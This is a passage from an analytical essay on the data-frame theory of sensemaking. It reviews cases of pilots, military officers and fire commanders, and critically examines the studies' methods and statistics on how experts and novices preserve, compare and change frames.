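The check was sensible but could not settle the question, because his belief that he was on course came from the faulty gyroscope. A Cessna also has a magnetic compass, and pilots normally reset the gyroscope against it during a flight because gyroscopes drift. Phillips and Battaglia do not mention whether Joe compared the two. If he was judging the direction of the runways by his gyroscope, even the correct runway would have looked about 20 degrees off. The discrepancy he ignored at the first airport may therefore have been a direct clue to the fault.

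### Knowledge shields and fixation

People often preserve a frame with what Sieck and colleagues call a knowledge shield, an argument they use to explain away contrary data. The term comes from work by Paul Feltovich and colleagues on how medical students hold on to misconceptions. Joe's idea that the first town had grown since the map came out is a simple example, and it was a good argument because towns do grow and maps go out of date. Knowledge can therefore help a person defend a wrong frame as well as replace it. Garden-path experiments have examined whether experts or novices defend wrong frames more.

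A knowledge shield is hard for the person using it to recognise, because each one explains away a single piece of data and may be reasonable. The growth of a town could not explain why a runway pointed the wrong way, so Joe needed a separate excuse. Being off course would have explained both the towns and the runways.

Phillips and Battaglia treat explaining away discrepant data as the same thing as fixation. This is too broad, since explaining away one odd reading may well be correct. Fixation is better understood as keeping a wrong frame after the evidence should have overturned it. In 1990 the psychologist Véronique De Keyser and the engineer David Woods described three forms of it among people who operate risky systems. APSF's *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, defines them for the operating room:

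- In a "this and only this" error, people consider only one diagnosis or solution.
- In an "everything but this" error, they do not consider the correct one.
- In an "everything is okay" error, they do not acknowledge that there is a problem.

Joe's calm at the first airport resembles an "everything is okay" error, although one odd runway was probably too little evidence for his calm to count as fixation. A pilot would be making an "everything but this" error if he blamed the map, then the wind, then his own arithmetic, but never the gyroscope.

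Sieck and colleagues classify all fixation errors as preserving, but only "this and only this" fits that description neatly. Someone who thinks everything is okay may never have questioned the frame. The pilot who keeps changing his explanation is in one sense not fixated, but all his explanations assume that the gyroscope works. This assumption can count as a frame under the theory, but then a person must be able to reframe and preserve at the same time.

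Psychologists can produce fixation in the laboratory with insight problems, puzzles in which the obvious approach fails. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) reports experiments with one such puzzle and considers how anaesthetists might use the results. The comparison is useful for studying how people escape from a single wrong idea, but less useful for "everything is okay" errors, because people who sit down to a puzzle already know there is something to solve.

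### When preserving is the right choice

Joe was wrong to trust his frame, but a pilot who doubted his position every time a town looked too large would be lost on most flights. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* notes that surprises are common in aviation and often have no consequences. In most such cases, the pilot is right to keep the frame. Case collections make preserving a frame look worse than it is, because people forget the many flights on which a town that looked too large really had grown.

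Data can also be wrong. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report by Woods and colleagues, gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when circulation is poor. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80% needs more than the number to decide whether the patient is short of oxygen or the device is at fault.

How long to wait depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. The same report describes an episode from the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, after an explosion had damaged the spacecraft and the oxygen pressure was falling. The controllers wanted to shut a valve on one of the fuel cells, as they had already done on another. This could not be undone, so two-thirds of the main spacecraft's power supply would be lost even if the pressure recovered. The flight director, Glynn Lunney, kept asking whether the pressure might be levelling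 off and agreed only when his controllers insisted they had no choice. He later called this "stalling". His reluctance was reasonable, because he could not have known that the explosion had already closed the valves on both cells and that they were already lost.

Joe faced the opposite risks. He had almost nothing to lose by doubting his position, since he could look for a landmark while he kept flying, but he could get further off course by ignoring his doubts. He probably should have started doubting earlier.

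Klein's group has described the choice between preserving a frame and reframing well, but the data-frame theory has no rule for when people should abandon a frame. Commoncog's summary covers only what can lead people to abandon one, which is being unable to explain a piece of data away or having too much data that doesn't fit. One problem is that someone who is good at finding excuses will take longer to reach that point. A rule could use a standard from outside the theory, such as how serious a mistake would be or how many separate excuses the frame needs.

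### Comparing frames

Phillips and Battaglia write that Joe did not compare frames, but this is debatable. After he noticed the trees, he saw on his map that the land was higher to the east and thought he might have drifted that way, though his instruments still showed him on course. He had two explanations in mind and was waiting to use the river to decide between them. If this does not count as comparing, the definition must require more than testing two frames against the same data. It might require, for instance, that the person work out both frames in some detail.

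Neonatal nurses meet the stricter standard. A nurse may keep gathering evidence that a premature baby is doing well while using the same observations to build a second case that the baby has an infection. She acts on whichever case becomes more convincing.

Sieck and colleagues collected a longer example of comparison from a major who worked in information operations in Afghanistan. In June 2002, he received reports that a provincial governor was associating with adversaries of the United States. Most of his colleagues thought the governor was hostile. The governor had no military background and no known ties to these adversaries in the previous ten years, so the major thought he just did not realise how the meetings looked. A second report in July, and then news that the governor had been away for two or three weeks, moved the major towards his colleagues' view.

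In August, the major finally considered a third explanation, that the governor was trying to improve relations between factions. The governor had hinted at this to a junior officer. At a meeting later that month, the governor listed everyone he had been seeing except the adversaries. The major and a senior officer took the omission as indirect confirmation of what he had said before, and the major was convinced.

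For nearly two months, then, the frames the major was comparing did not include the one he eventually accepted. His last piece of evidence was also weaker than he thought, since a hostile governor would have left the same names off the list. Sieck and colleagues present bridge-building as the true explanation, but their timeline supports it mainly with the governor's own words and the officers' interpretation of them. Comparing frames is only as reliable as the evidence that distinguishes them, and people attached to one frame can easily mistake neutral evidence for support.

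Sometimes a person can create the evidence. Phillips and Battaglia describe the commander of an Aegis ship who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. He locked his weapon sights on it, and the pilot turned and flew away. The commander concluded that the aircraft was hostile but not a threat for the moment. A friendly pilot might also have turned away, so the turn was better evidence about the immediate danger than about whose aircraft it was.

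### Seeking a frame and reframing

At the Ohio River, Joe could no longer explain away the differences between the map and what he saw. The bends and the smokestacks did not match the stretch of river he should have been crossing, and neither could have changed much since the map came out. He now knew he was lost and had to find out where he was.

Seeking a frame is this kind of deliberate search for new anchors. The river was a much better anchor than the towns because it was distinctive and could not have moved. While he was still unsure of his position, Joe was already counting on the river to establish it.

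Joe reframed when he found the matching bends on his map. In Sieck and colleagues' description, reframing can include recovering discarded data, reinterpreting other data and revising goals. Joe's case includes all three. The first town looked too large because it was a different town. The runways belonged to other airports, and the trees grew on the higher ground to the east. He replaced his planned route with one that used the river as a guide. It is not clear how many of these reinterpretations Joe made in the air and how many are Phillips and Battaglia's, but they show why an observation that a person has set aside can still be useful later.

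The two activities nearly merge in Joe's case, because the anchor that ended his search also gave him the new frame. They are easier to tell apart when the search is long or fails.

Joe's new frame explained where he was but not how he had got there. The gyroscope fault that mechanics later found is about the right size to explain an error of 30 to 40 miles. A Cessna covers about 100 miles in the planned 45 minutes, and a heading that is wrong by 20 degrees would take it about 35 miles off course over that distance.

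### When the process stops

Sensemaking stops when data and frame agree well enough. According to Commoncog, the person then feels satisfied and turns to deciding what to do. Sensemaking starts again only if the person encounters enough data that the frame cannot explain.

What counts as "well enough" depends on the person's purpose. Joe stopped at the river without knowing what had gone wrong, because he needed a position to fly from and now had one. Captain B. wanted to explain an accident, so he could not stop until he had a cause.

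The stopping condition is a weak standard of good reasoning. Joe's data and frame also agreed after the first town, once he supposed that the town had grown. People can make the two agree by changing the frame or by discounting the data, and they may be equally satisfied either way. The condition describes when people stop looking, but it doesn't show whether they have understood the situation or explained the problem away.

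### Airline pilots after a surprise

Klein's group collected nearly all of these incidents itself. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) used the same activities to analyze new cases. They were working on a European project about how airline crews handle unexpected events.

The researchers interviewed 20 pilots from western European airlines for 50 to 90 minutes each, drawing partly on the critical decision method. The pilots had flown 10,892 hours on average, and 14 were instructors or examiners. They described 48 recent cases in which something had surprised them, whether or not anyone had been in danger. The researchers tagged each case with the sensemaking activities they saw in it, then compared the cases to find out what helped or hindered reframing.

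Nine kinds of difficulty were identified, including missing cues, sudden changes, poor knowledge of the automated systems, and confusion about who was supposed to do what. Pilots most often reported trouble interpreting cues when there were too many or they conflicted.

One of the cases is a clear "this and only this" error. A first officer was alone in the cockpit when a warning showed that the fuel tanks were out of balance. He saw a 600-kilogram difference, decided that fuel was leaking, and took out the leak checklist. When the captain came back, he accepted the diagnosis. The checklist included steps for ruling out other causes, but the two men looked for evidence of a leak and shut down a healthy engine. They never noticed that one tank still held as much fuel as before take-off. A leak on the other side would not explain this, because the engine on the full side would still have burned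 its own fuel. The real fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, which controls the flow of fuel between the two sides. Another pilot told the interviewers that checklists "encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem".

In a second case, a crew was descending when a warning indicated that the airspeed sensors disagreed, but all the airspeed indicators showed the same speed. The pilots assumed that the warning system was at fault, which preserved their frame. Then the display showed a failure of the wind shear system, and the automatic throttle added power until the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain switched off the automation and flew by hand, although the crew had not worked out what was wrong.

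Rankin and colleagues call this abandoning the search for a frame and propose adding it to the six activities. The pilot gives up trying to explain the problem and simplifies the aircraft until a familiar frame, ordinary manual flying, applies again. Their other addition is rapid frame-switching, in which a pilot has only seconds to change frames. In one case, a captain new to his aircraft meant to disconnect the automatic throttle during an approach but pressed the nearby button that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The nose rose to 30 degrees, and the aircraft had gained 600 to 700 feet by the time he disconnected the automation.

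Rapid frame-switching is probably reframing under severe time pressure, so the theory can cover it without a new category. Abandoning the search is a more important addition because it changes when sensemaking can stop. The captain stopped although his data and frame did not agree, because he had to control the aircraft whether he understood it or not. Another crew turned back to the airport because the autopilot kept disconnecting soon after take-off and they could not tell why. People can evidently stop trying to make sense of a problem once they can act safely without an explanation.

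The study also shows that the definitions can be interpreted in different ways. One crew heard a warning that they had left the correct descent path. They continued the landing because their instruments showed nothing wrong and they could see in daylight that they were where they should be. An inaccurate air-pressure value from the airport had caused the warning. This is a good example of preserving as Phillips and Battaglia define it, because the crew questioned the frame and rightly kept it, but Rankin and colleagues list it as questioning and seeking a frame. They list preserving for a crew who thought the autopilot was flying a climb when it had disconnected. These pilots had nothing to explain away, since the aircraft at first behaved just as it would have with the autopilot on. If preserving includes cases in which nobody notices anything odd, it no longer depends on doubt and covers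 most of ordinary life.

The study is a fairly weak test of the theory. The researchers began with the theory's categories, so it is not surprising that they found them. They do not report how often each activity occurred or how closely different readers agreed on the tags, and they treat the pilots' stories as approximate accounts. Still, researchers outside Klein's group could apply the activities to cases that group had not chosen, and they found at least one thing the original list had missed. They also found the process messier than the model's diagram suggests, as crews sometimes went through several activities very quickly or did two together.

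### Stress as an obstacle to reframing

Later cockpit research has focused on why pilots fail to reframe. Much of it comes from a Dutch group around Annemarie Landman, which distinguishes startle, a sudden stress reaction, from surprise, the response to a mismatch between events and expectations. Landman (2017) holds that both can impair a pilot's performance, but in different ways. She attributes some surprises to the growing complexity of automated systems, whose many flight modes can make it hard for a pilot to follow what the aircraft is doing.

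Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, describe surprise as a natural trigger for adjusting one's frame and conclude that stress can severely impair this adjustment. Even a minor surprise can make pilots react by reflex before they have analysed the situation. According to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, which draws on this work, pilots' attention also narrows to confirming the wrong frame, and they stop looking for other information. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, suggest why reframing would be vulnerable to stress. Surprise interrupts automatic processing and directs attention to the unexpected event, but working out a new understanding takes deliberate effort, which a stressed pilot may not be able to make.

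On the Dutch account, a pilot may fixate despite having the right frame, because he or she can't use it at that moment. The data-frame theory mostly leaves out this cause. Klein's group explains poor sensemaking chiefly by what people know, so in their view people fixate because they don't know enough to doubt the frame or build another.

A 2013 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which Rankin and colleagues cite, fits both views. Airline pilots responded quickly to abnormal events presented as they had been in training. When similar events occurred in a different context, the pilots failed to recognise them and recall the right response. They clearly had the knowledge, but it may have been tied too closely to the training scenario, or surprise may have kept them from using it.

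Accident reports can illustrate a model, but they are unlikely to settle the matter because investigators often have to guess what a crew believed. *Conceptual Models of Startle, Surprise and Automation Bias* applies the Dutch model and two others to four such reports, including the one on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018. Simulator studies are more promising because the researchers choose the fault and know exactly when each cue appeared.

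The answer affects how airlines should train pilots. Rankin and colleagues want training to include more unexpected situations, so that pilots build richer frames and practise changing them. If stress is the main obstacle, pilots will also need a way to calm down before they can use those frames.

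## Evidence from the military: how experts and novices differ

Klein's group explains good and poor sensemaking mainly by what people know, partly because its studies of soldiers seemed to rule out the idea that experts reason better. Phillips and Battaglia expected experts to use more complex reasoning strategies than novices and were surprised to find that they did not. They concluded that experts succeed because they have a larger and more accurate stock of fragmentary mental models from which to build a frame.

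Most of the evidence comes from Army officers in information operations. *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise* (Sieck, Peluso and colleagues, 2004) compares them to American political strategists working abroad. The specialty was so new that several officers, including some whom colleagues had nominated as experts, said it had no experts yet.

### Situation reports from Bosnia

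In the project's first year, six experts and six novices read situation reports that the researchers had adapted from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. Each of the three scenarios had 11 to 17 reports. Participants read one report at a time and commented on what was going on, especially anything that higher headquarters needed to know. The researchers interrupted at important points to ask for more detail.

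One scenario, *Preparing for Winter*, was about refugees moving into camps before the cold weather. Messages about supply routes and official visits were mixed with signs of a sewage problem in one camp. Nobody fixed it, cholera broke out, and refugees who left for another camp took the disease with them. Some of the other messages were unrelated to any of the main themes, so a reader could not easily tell early on what the real problem was.

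All 12 participants looked for connections between messages, even irrelevant ones. Both groups used the same kinds of causal inference and recognised that an event could have several causes, but the experts made more connections. Novices sometimes listed several causes and effects without knowing how to link them, and they were more likely to dismiss an important message as noise. The experts more often mentioned something to keep in mind, a problem to anticipate or an action to take. Sieck and colleagues call the experts' understanding "functional" and the novices' "abstract", because the novices tried to understand the events without much thought about how to influence them.

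The researchers inferred that teaching novices to think like experts would help little, since novices were already trying to make the right connections. But they also found that experts were more likely to question the quality of the data, while novices tended to take reports at face value. Doubting a report is a way of thinking, and it seems novices could learn it.

Experts had more to say and usually finished one scenario in the two-hour session, while most novices finished two. One expert and three novices worked through the third scenario. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore be due to differences between the scenarios.

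### Counting the officers' remarks

In the third year, the team went back to the transcripts of 11 participants, five of them experts. Coders who did not know the hypotheses divided each person's summaries of the situation into single statements and classified each statement by type and story line. They agreed fairly well on type (a kappa of .70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on story line (.52).

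| Type of remark | Experts | Novices | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking, as a share of all relevant remarks | .68 | .78 | .063 |
| Decision making, as a share of all relevant remarks | .22 | .11 | same test |
| Elaborating, as a share of sensemaking remarks | .64 | .61 | .584 |
| Questioning, as a share of sensemaking remarks | .32 | .37 | same test |
| Comparing, as a share of sensemaking remarks | .05 | .02 | same test |

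The last three rows are the best quantitative evidence that experts and novices use the same strategies. They cover only three of the theory's six activities, because the data were too sparse to identify preserving, seeking a frame or reframing. The coders also counted any request for information and any admission of not understanding as questioning. In the theory, questioning a frame means noticing an anomaly, but the coders had a separate category for that and put no remarks in it. The comparison therefore shows mostly that experts and novices asked for information at similar rates.

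The figures for comparing frames are even less informative. With only about 230 remarks in all, .05 and .02 represent a handful of statements, too few to show whether experts compare frames twice as often as novices or no more often.

Sieck and colleagues put more weight on a difference in the order of people's remarks. They numbered each person's remarks from first to last, then subtracted the average position of the sensemaking remarks from that of the decision-making remarks. A large gap means that the person worked out what was happening before proposing what to do. The gap averaged 13.18 for experts and 3.75 for novices, which the researchers call their most striking result. The p value was .101, above the usual threshold of .05. A difference at least this large between the groups would turn up about one time in ten if experts and novices did not really differ. The gap also depends on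 how much a person says, because remarks can be further apart in a longer transcript, and the experts talked more.

Experts seemed more confident too. They used fewer qualifiers such as "maybe" and "possibly" (.164 per remark, against .273 for novices), but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = .085).

These p values are probably too low, at least for the qualifiers and the shares in the table. The tests treat every remark as a separate observation, although all the remarks came from 11 people. One hesitant officer can supply dozens of qualifiers, which are little evidence of how novices in general speak. The measure of order avoids this problem because each person has a single score, but that leaves very few scores to compare.

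With so few participants, the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The novices were also experienced soldiers, with an average of 18 years in the Army compared with 20.3 for the experts. They differed mainly in having about one year of experience in information operations instead of four. The two groups might well reason alike even if both reason differently from recruits or civilians.

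### The Afghan governor

The 60 participants in the next two experiments had a wider range of experience. They included 20 laypeople from around Dayton, Ohio; 23 novices who had nearly finished training in information operations; and 17 people with field experience. Colleagues had named four of the 17 as experts.

Each participant read a short version of the story of the Afghan governor who kept meeting adversaries of the United States. It included the evidence on both sides but left out the ending. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the situation, thought aloud about what was going on and what else they would want to know, and then rated their confidence again.

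| Response | Laypeople | Novices | Field-experienced | Groups in the test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hypotheses | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 | Field and novices | .033 |
| Considered that he was pro-US | 50% | 17% | 47% | All three | .050 |
| Questioned the evidence against him | 45% | 65% | 77% | Field and laypeople | .052 |
| Suspended judgment | 30% | 57% | 59% | Laypeople and everyone else | .044 |
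| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% | All three | .003 |

The number of hypotheses did not rise steadily with experience. Laypeople considered more hypotheses than trained novices did, and not significantly fewer than people with field experience. Novices were also much less likely to consider that the governor might be on the American side. Their training may have made them suspicious, since many American personnel in Afghanistan at the time assumed that all government officials there were corrupt. The difference could also be due to chance.

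Almost nobody thought of the explanation the researchers regarded as correct, that the governor was trying to build bridges between factions. The coders found a hypothesis of this kind in 12% of the field-experienced group, 5% of laypeople and none of the novices, or three of the 60 participants. Their failure is understandable, since the major who lived through the incident took about two months to consider this explanation. But the experiment gives little reason to think that experience leads people to the right frame in a case like this.

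The result on suspending judgment is weaker than it looks. Novices and field-experienced participants were almost identical on this measure, so field experience cannot explain the difference from laypeople. The two raters also initially agreed in only 56% of cases on whether a participant had suspended judgment, which is hardly better than chance for a yes-or-no question. They settled the rest by discussion.

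The result for culture is stronger: mentions of it rose clearly with experience, and the raters agreed in 90% of cases. Sieck and colleagues made well over a dozen comparisons in this experiment, so about one would probably pass the .05 threshold by chance, but the p value for culture was .003, which is harder to dismiss. The result supports the idea that experience gives people relevant knowledge. Even so, a participant could meet the criterion just by remarking that culture mattered, without knowing anything about how an Afghan governor would deal with his rivals.

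Laypeople began less confident than the others, averaging 53% against about 70%, although the difference was no longer significant after they had thought aloud. The more confident groups were also readier to suspend judgment, which Sieck and colleagues see as an apparent contradiction. Confidence and suspended judgment may be compatible, because someone can be quite sure that a situation is still unclear.

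### Dunbar's experiments and the Kosovo buses

The other experiment examined what people do after noticing something that does not fit. Sieck and colleagues modelled it on the psychologist Kevin Dunbar's 1993 research on scientific discovery, in which people ran simulated experiments to find out how some genes control others. The task followed the work of the biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob, and participants started from the biologists' mistaken hypothesis. The participants' results soon contradicted it. Some kept looking for evidence to support the hypothesis, and none of them discovered the real mechanism. Others made explaining the odd results their new goal, and they tended to find the mechanism.

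Dunbar then observed biologists in their own laboratories and reported in 1995 that the more experienced ones were more willing to drop a hypothesis and investigate a surprising result. They paid particular attention to surprises in their control conditions. Some very experienced scientists went too far and threw out good data that supported their hypothesis.

Sieck and colleagues wanted to know whether experienced information operations personnel would also respond to a surprise by looking for its cause. The same 60 people read about an incident in Kosovo, where American troops were escorting Serb students from their enclaves to college. The students' bus travelled between two armoured vehicles. To save money, the commander cut the escort to one vehicle and then to none, with a lightly armed guard on the bus. The commander also ran a campaign to convince students that air surveillance would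 keep them safe. At first, 60 to 80 students rode each day. The number fell to between 50 and 60 after the first cut and to 10 after the second.

In the real incident, the students said they had stopped riding because of the lack of security. The commander told his teams to find out why they felt unsafe, and some students then explained that their mothers would not let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students make such decisions themselves, so they had aimed the whole campaign at the wrong people. Their cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had missed the problem too.

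Participants did not read this part. The researchers recorded whether participants asked why the students had stopped riding and whether they considered that someone other than the students might be deciding.

| Question | Laypeople (20) | Novices (23) | Field-experienced, excluding experts (13) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the students stop riding? | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| Who decides? | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

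The 50% rate for experts represents two people. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked each question, compared with three of the other 43. The published test gives p = .02, but this type of test is unreliable when the expected numbers are so small. An exact test on the same counts gives about .035, which is still significant but would not be if one of the five had not asked.

About 73% of participants recognised the drop in riders as the main problem, and laypeople did so about as often as experienced personnel. This fits poorly with the theory, since the 2007 chapter holds, according to Commoncog, that experts have more specific expectations and therefore notice violations of them more quickly. However, a fall from 60 riders to 10 is hard to miss, and the researchers did not measure how quickly participants noticed it. Experienced personnel and laypeople did differ in what they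 asked next.

Asking better questions did not produce better answers in this experiment. Only three people suggested that the students' families might be deciding, and experience made no difference. (The reported statistic fits one of the 17 people with field experience and two of the other 43.) With so few correct answers, the experiment could hardly have detected an advantage. Participants also got no replies to their questions, whereas Dunbar's participants could run another experiment and see what happened. The experiment therefore did not test whether asking why would have led them to the mothers, as it did in Kosovo.

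Training alone seems to have contributed little, because the novices had nearly finished their course and still asked these questions about as rarely as laypeople. Field experience may have taught the others to ask them. But participants were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the Army may instead send its more inquisitive people into the field.

### Training lieutenants for an ambush

If sensemaking depends on specific knowledge, people should improve when they acquire that knowledge, but only on problems where it applies. Klein's group examined this by having young Marine Corps lieutenants each command a simulated platoon waiting to ambush enemy scouts. The lieutenants followed events on an electronic map, listened to radio messages and gave orders. An experienced tactician played the other roles and mentored them by asking about their reasoning.

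Each training scenario contained a different trap. In one, a lieutenant could spring the ambush too early, and in another, the enemy could attack his flank. Phillips and Battaglia report that in a pilot study, lieutenants who had fallen into one trap were no better at anticipating the next, even though the terrain, units and mission stayed the same. They took this as evidence that the lieutenants were not acquiring a general sensemaking skill. However, they give no figures for the pilot, and a few hours of practice may be too little to develop one.

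The researchers then designed test scenarios on slightly different terrain that repeated particular traps. *Sensemaking* (Baxter, Harris-Thompson and Phillips, 2004) describes the experiment in full. Ten second lieutenants finishing basic officer training at Quantico, Virginia, were randomly split into two groups. Each group took one test untrained, practised two scenarios with a mentor, and then took the other test, which repeated the two traps they had just practised. The groups took the tests in opposite order, so each test had an untrained group and a trained one.

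A lieutenant earned up to three points for each desired action, such as guarding his flank or telling his men to hold fire until the whole enemy unit was within range. He lost five points if he failed to apply one of the two lessons in the test. On the test about guarding the flank and staying hidden, untrained lieutenants averaged 13.8 points and trained ones 32.5 (t = 2.69). On the test about holding fire and watching for unconventional scouts, untrained lieutenants averaged 22.5 and trained ones 47.8 (t = 2.85). With ten participants, these t values correspond to p values of about .03 and .02.

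Baxter and colleagues write that each group had five members, but their numbers fit groups of four and six. Five whole-number scores cannot average 22.5 or 32.5, and the percentages of lessons learned do not fit groups of five either. The discrepancy is a reason for caution in a study this small, though it does not overturn the result.

A more serious problem is that the untrained test was always a lieutenant's first scenario and the trained test his fourth. By then he'd had more practice with the map, the radio and the mission. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that this practice could explain the results, but reject the explanation because the interviews showed that trained lieutenants understood the situation better. General practice could have improved their understanding too. A third group that practised on the wrong traps before each test would have separated the two effects. Without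 one, the claim that only specific knowledge carried over still depends heavily on the pilot.

The transcripts do show what that knowledge could look like. In one test, civilians wander into the platoon's position. An untrained lieutenant told his men to send the civilians home and later called them "interference". A trained lieutenant detained a farmer and his son and had their truck camouflaged in case the enemy recognised it. He said he did not want them to do what civilians had done in the previous scenario.

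Baxter and colleagues call this exceptional situation awareness, and concealing the truck was a thoughtful precaution. But the lieutenant was certain that the civilians were enemy sympathisers, even though their story had checked out. He earned credit for detaining them, and the scoring could not distinguish a lieutenant who had learned to judge which civilians were a risk from one who had learned to detain everybody.

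All the military experiments also took place in conditions very different from combat. The lieutenants had time pressure and a stream of radio messages, but they were not in physical danger. Padan and Ben Shalom (2020), in *Sensemaking of Military Leaders*, observe that research often concentrates on high-ranking leaders and that less is known about how lower-level commanders make sense of close combat, where physical danger makes emotional as well as cognitive demands.

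### Learning from experts' answers

One-to-one mentoring is expensive, so Klein's group also tried to teach experts' knowledge through a written exercise based on the *Preparing for Winter* scenario. Trainees wrote down their interpretation of each report and then read how four experts had interpreted it. The experts' answers were similar but not identical. Phillips and Battaglia considered this an advantage because the agreement made the answers more credible and the differences revealed different kinds of expertise. Trainees asked for more background information and for the experts' email addresses, though their attention flagged after about an hour. The team did not test whether the trainees had learned from the exercise.

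*ShadowBox*, a later version of this idea that the New York fire chief Neil Hintze devised, has had a proper trial. At each decision point in a scenario, trainees rank several options and write down their reasons, then compare both with those of an expert panel. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, used the method to teach troops how to deal with civilians without antagonising them.

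Twenty-nine Marines who saw the panel's answers chose the same first option as the panel 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their fourth. Another 31 Marines worked through the same scenarios without seeing the panel's answers and matched it 44% of the time in the fourth, a significant difference (p = .02). This design is stronger than the ambush study's because both groups had equal practice. In a second trial, 30 Army lieutenants improved from 48% to 58%, but the trial had no comparison group.

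The scores measure agreement with a panel of experts, so they depend on who was on the panel. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five, who had extensive combat experience but whose answers did not reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. Trainees may have learned to understand these encounters better, or they may only have learned to match the remaining three experts' answers. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know how the scores relate to performance on the job.

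The trial also complicates the conclusion from the ambush pilot. Its four scenarios differed considerably, from managing foreign kitchen workers to calming a crowd after Marines had accidentally injured three children. Yet what the trainees learned carried over from one to the next, probably because one broad frame, gaining people's trust, was useful in all of them. Knowledge can evidently be specific to a type of work and still apply to many situations within it.

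### Acting to produce data

The Bosnia experts' functional understanding suggests that experienced people may also have the advantage of knowing how to act on a situation to learn more about it, which Phillips and Battaglia call "shaking the tree". Their example is the Aegis commander who locked his weapons on an approaching aircraft.

Probing like this works only if the person knows what the different responses would mean. The commander had to know that the pilot would notice the weapons lock, and how a hostile or friendly pilot would probably respond. He also had to judge the risk, since locking weapons on a nervous pilot could start the fight he was trying to avoid. In the ambush exercises, the mentors encouraged lieutenants to probe for information but kept asking how they would do so without giving away their position.

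Baxter and colleagues consider whether probing might be one of the few general sensemaking skills. They conclude that advice to collect more information is not much use by itself, because the hard part is knowing what information is needed and how to get it. That seems right, but the general habit may still matter, because a novice who never thinks of provoking a response will not look for the best way to do it.

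The evidence that experts do this more often is thin. The Aegis incident concerns one commander, with no novice in the same position for comparison. Phillips and Battaglia describe the Bosnia novices as passive recipients who took no action, but nobody in that experiment could affect the next report. The experts showed their readiness to act only by talking about actions. The same tendency appears in the recoded transcripts, where a larger share of the experts' remarks concerned decision making, though the difference fell just short of significance.

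### Knowledge and strategy

Klein's group has claimed that experts differ from novices in knowledge and not in strategy, but its own results don't support so firm a claim. Phillips and Battaglia write that no general strategies for sensemaking work across domains. Yet in the same paper they call comparing frames a "strategy" and say they believe highly experienced people use it more often. Sieck and colleagues are more cautious in their final report. They found no differences in how much time experts and novices spent on each activity, but experts separated sensemaking from decision making and asked better questions about anomalies.

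The two questions in the bus experiment show why it is difficult to separate what experts know from a general habit of questioning. Experienced personnel asked both questions more often than novices did. Asking "Who decides?" depends on knowing how information operations work, since an officer has to identify the right person to persuade. Someone with no special knowledge could ask "Why did they stop?" about almost any surprise. If the difference on that question is real, experience changes the general habit as well as what people know.

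The theory's defenders could reply that people ask why only when they know enough to realise that the obvious explanation is inadequate. Many participants may have thought it obvious that students would stop riding once their escort disappeared. An experienced officer might have known that a campaign can fail because it reached the wrong audience, and so have seen that something still needed explaining. This reply is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what participants knew, so it cannot show whether the reply is correct.

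Sieck and colleagues further blur the distinction between knowledge and strategy in their definitions. They count routines, or knowing how to get things done, as a kind of expert knowledge, and they describe sensemaking strategies as a type of mental routine. By these definitions, an expert who used a better strategy would also have more knowledge, so the claim that experts differ from novices in knowledge could never be wrong. The claim can be tested only if knowledge means only facts and causal connections about a particular kind of work.

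In that narrower form, the positive half of the claim has reasonable support from the attention to culture in the governor experiment and, less securely, from the ambush training. The negative half, that experts and novices use the same strategies, comes from a first study with 12 officers and a recoding of 11 of the same transcripts. Those data show that novices can make the same basic kinds of inference as experts, but the data are too few and too coarsely coded to show that novices make those inferences at the right moment or are as likely as experts to doubt a report that seems to fit.

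## Evidence from firefighting

Officers in charge of a fire face physical danger, which the Army experiments lacked. Klein's company interviewed such officers in 1985, sixteen years before it began work on the data-frame theory. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) examines how experienced commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds to decide.

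### How fire commanders choose

The 26 officers came from seven fire departments and had at least 12 years of experience each, with an average of 23. The interviewers used an early form of the critical decision method, asking about every point in a difficult incident at which the officer could have acted differently. The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points. By the officers' estimates, they had made about 85% of the decisions in less than a minute.

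| How the commander settled the decision | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 124 | 79% |
| Recalled a particular past event | 3 | 2% |
| Worked out a new option | 11 | 7% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station, where several fire chiefs conferred for hours. Elsewhere in their report, the researchers give the total number of comparisons as 16.

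The low share of comparisons depends partly on what counts as a decision point. The researchers counted one wherever the officer had an alternative, even if he had never thought of it. Sometimes the researchers suggested the alternative themselves, including options that only a foolish novice would consider. An officer can't compare options he hasn't thought of, so this way of counting makes comparison look rare. The officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 points, and they compared options at 16 of those, more than half.

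The main finding holds despite this objection, because at most decision points the officers remembered only one action. The interviewers probably did not lead them to that answer, since they had expected commanders to compare two options at a time and asked about deliberation first. It is harder to rule out that some officers briefly considered an alternative and later forgot it. The researchers also did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way.

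Klein and colleagues summarised their findings in the recognition-primed decision model, which works roughly as follows.

1. The commander recognises a familiar type of situation from the visible cues, the goals and an understanding of what is causing what.
2. Recognition brings expectations about what will happen next, along with the usual actions for such a situation, the most typical first.
3. If there is time, the commander checks the first action, often by imagining how it would go.
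4. The commander carries it out, adapts it, or rejects it and considers the next one.

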